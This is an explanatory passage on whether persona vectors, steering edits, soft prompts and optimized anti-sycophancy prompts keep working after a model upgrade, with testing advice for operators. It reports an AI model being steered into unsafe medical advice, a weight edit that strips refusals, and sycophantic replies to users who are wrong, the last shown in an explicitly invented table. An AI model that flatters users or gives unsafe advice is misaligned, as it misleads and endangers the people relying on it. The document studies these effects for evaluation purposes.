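Persona vectors can also transfer in the other direction, from a fine-tuned model back to the original, as Zeng and colleagues found with their "evil" vector. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* with a model they had trained to give unsafe medical advice. They built a difference-of-means vector from its unsafe and safe answers and added it to the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which then gave unsafe advice on medicine and other subjects. The effect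 was strongest at the middle layers and often small at early or late ones.

Some developers build steering into the weights so that it needs no hook. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits survive later training in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An edit that removed refusals lost 69% of its effect on average after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning weakened the effect even though it reversed only 0.4% of the edit itself, so an operator can't confirm that steering still works by checking that the edit is still in the weights.

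Soft prompts, like vectors, work only with the model they were tuned for. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to convert soft prompts that store users' preferences for use with a different model. On Amazon film and television ratings, training the network on 2,000 users took about half an hour, compared with 24 hours to retrain every user's prompt.

An optimized prompt has the advantage that anyone can paste it into a new model. But if it no longer works there, no error message appears, so the operator may not notice without testing it.

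### What to do at an upgrade

Before the old model becomes unavailable, an operator should choose a fixed set of test questions and save the model's replies to them, both with and without the optimized prompt. For sycophancy, the set should include users who are right, users who are wrong, long conversations, and some questions that test refusals and factual accuracy. The operator should also keep a separate set unused until the end, because repairs will look better than they are on any questions used to guide them.

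The operator also has to check whatever grades the replies. Casey and colleagues compared several automatic measures with human judgements. On one set of questions, a widely used measure accepted all eight answers that people had marked wrong, while the company's own measure accepted none. Eight answers is a small sample, but it was enough to show that the widely used measure was useless for this purpose.

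The new model should then answer the same questions without a prompt, with a plain instruction and with the old optimized prompt. All three are necessary, as these invented rates of sycophantic replies to users who are wrong show:

| Sycophantic replies (%) | No prompt | Plain instruction | Old optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| New model A | 40 | 32 | 22 |
| New model B | 21 | 12 | 20 |
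| New model C | 40 | 18 | 38 |

The optimized prompt still works on model A. On model B, it gets the same score as on the old model, but this is weak evidence of transfer because model B was already less sycophantic and the prompt contributes only one point. On model C, the prompt fails, while the plain instruction works well. With 200 questions, a rate near 20% has a standard error of almost three points, so the difference between 20% and 22% could easily be chance.

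If the old prompt no longer works well enough, the next step depends on what kind of prompt it is and whether the new model is open:

- For a readable prompt, the operator can look at the failures, consult the new model's prompting guide and change the relevant instructions, as Tripathi and colleagues did. An automatic optimizer should also see the successes, so that it doesn't delete useful parts.
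- For an unreadable prompt on an open model, the operator has to rebuild the persona direction and repeat the search. The old prompt can serve as a seed, but some runs should start elsewhere in case it is a poor starting point.
- For an unreadable prompt on a closed model, the operator can search on several open models and test the resulting prompts on the closed one as ordinary text.

Testing many candidates this way can be cheap. A RESGA search ends with up to 100 prompts, and trying 100 prompts on 200 questions each takes 20,000 short requests. Lesort and colleagues paid about $0.17 per 1,000 requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and at that price the test would cost less than $4. The best prompt's score will be partly due to luck, so the operator should test that prompt again on the unused questions.

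The choice between the new prompt and the plain instruction should also be based on those questions. If the two do about equally well, the instruction is the better choice, because someone can rewrite it in a few minutes when the next model arrives.
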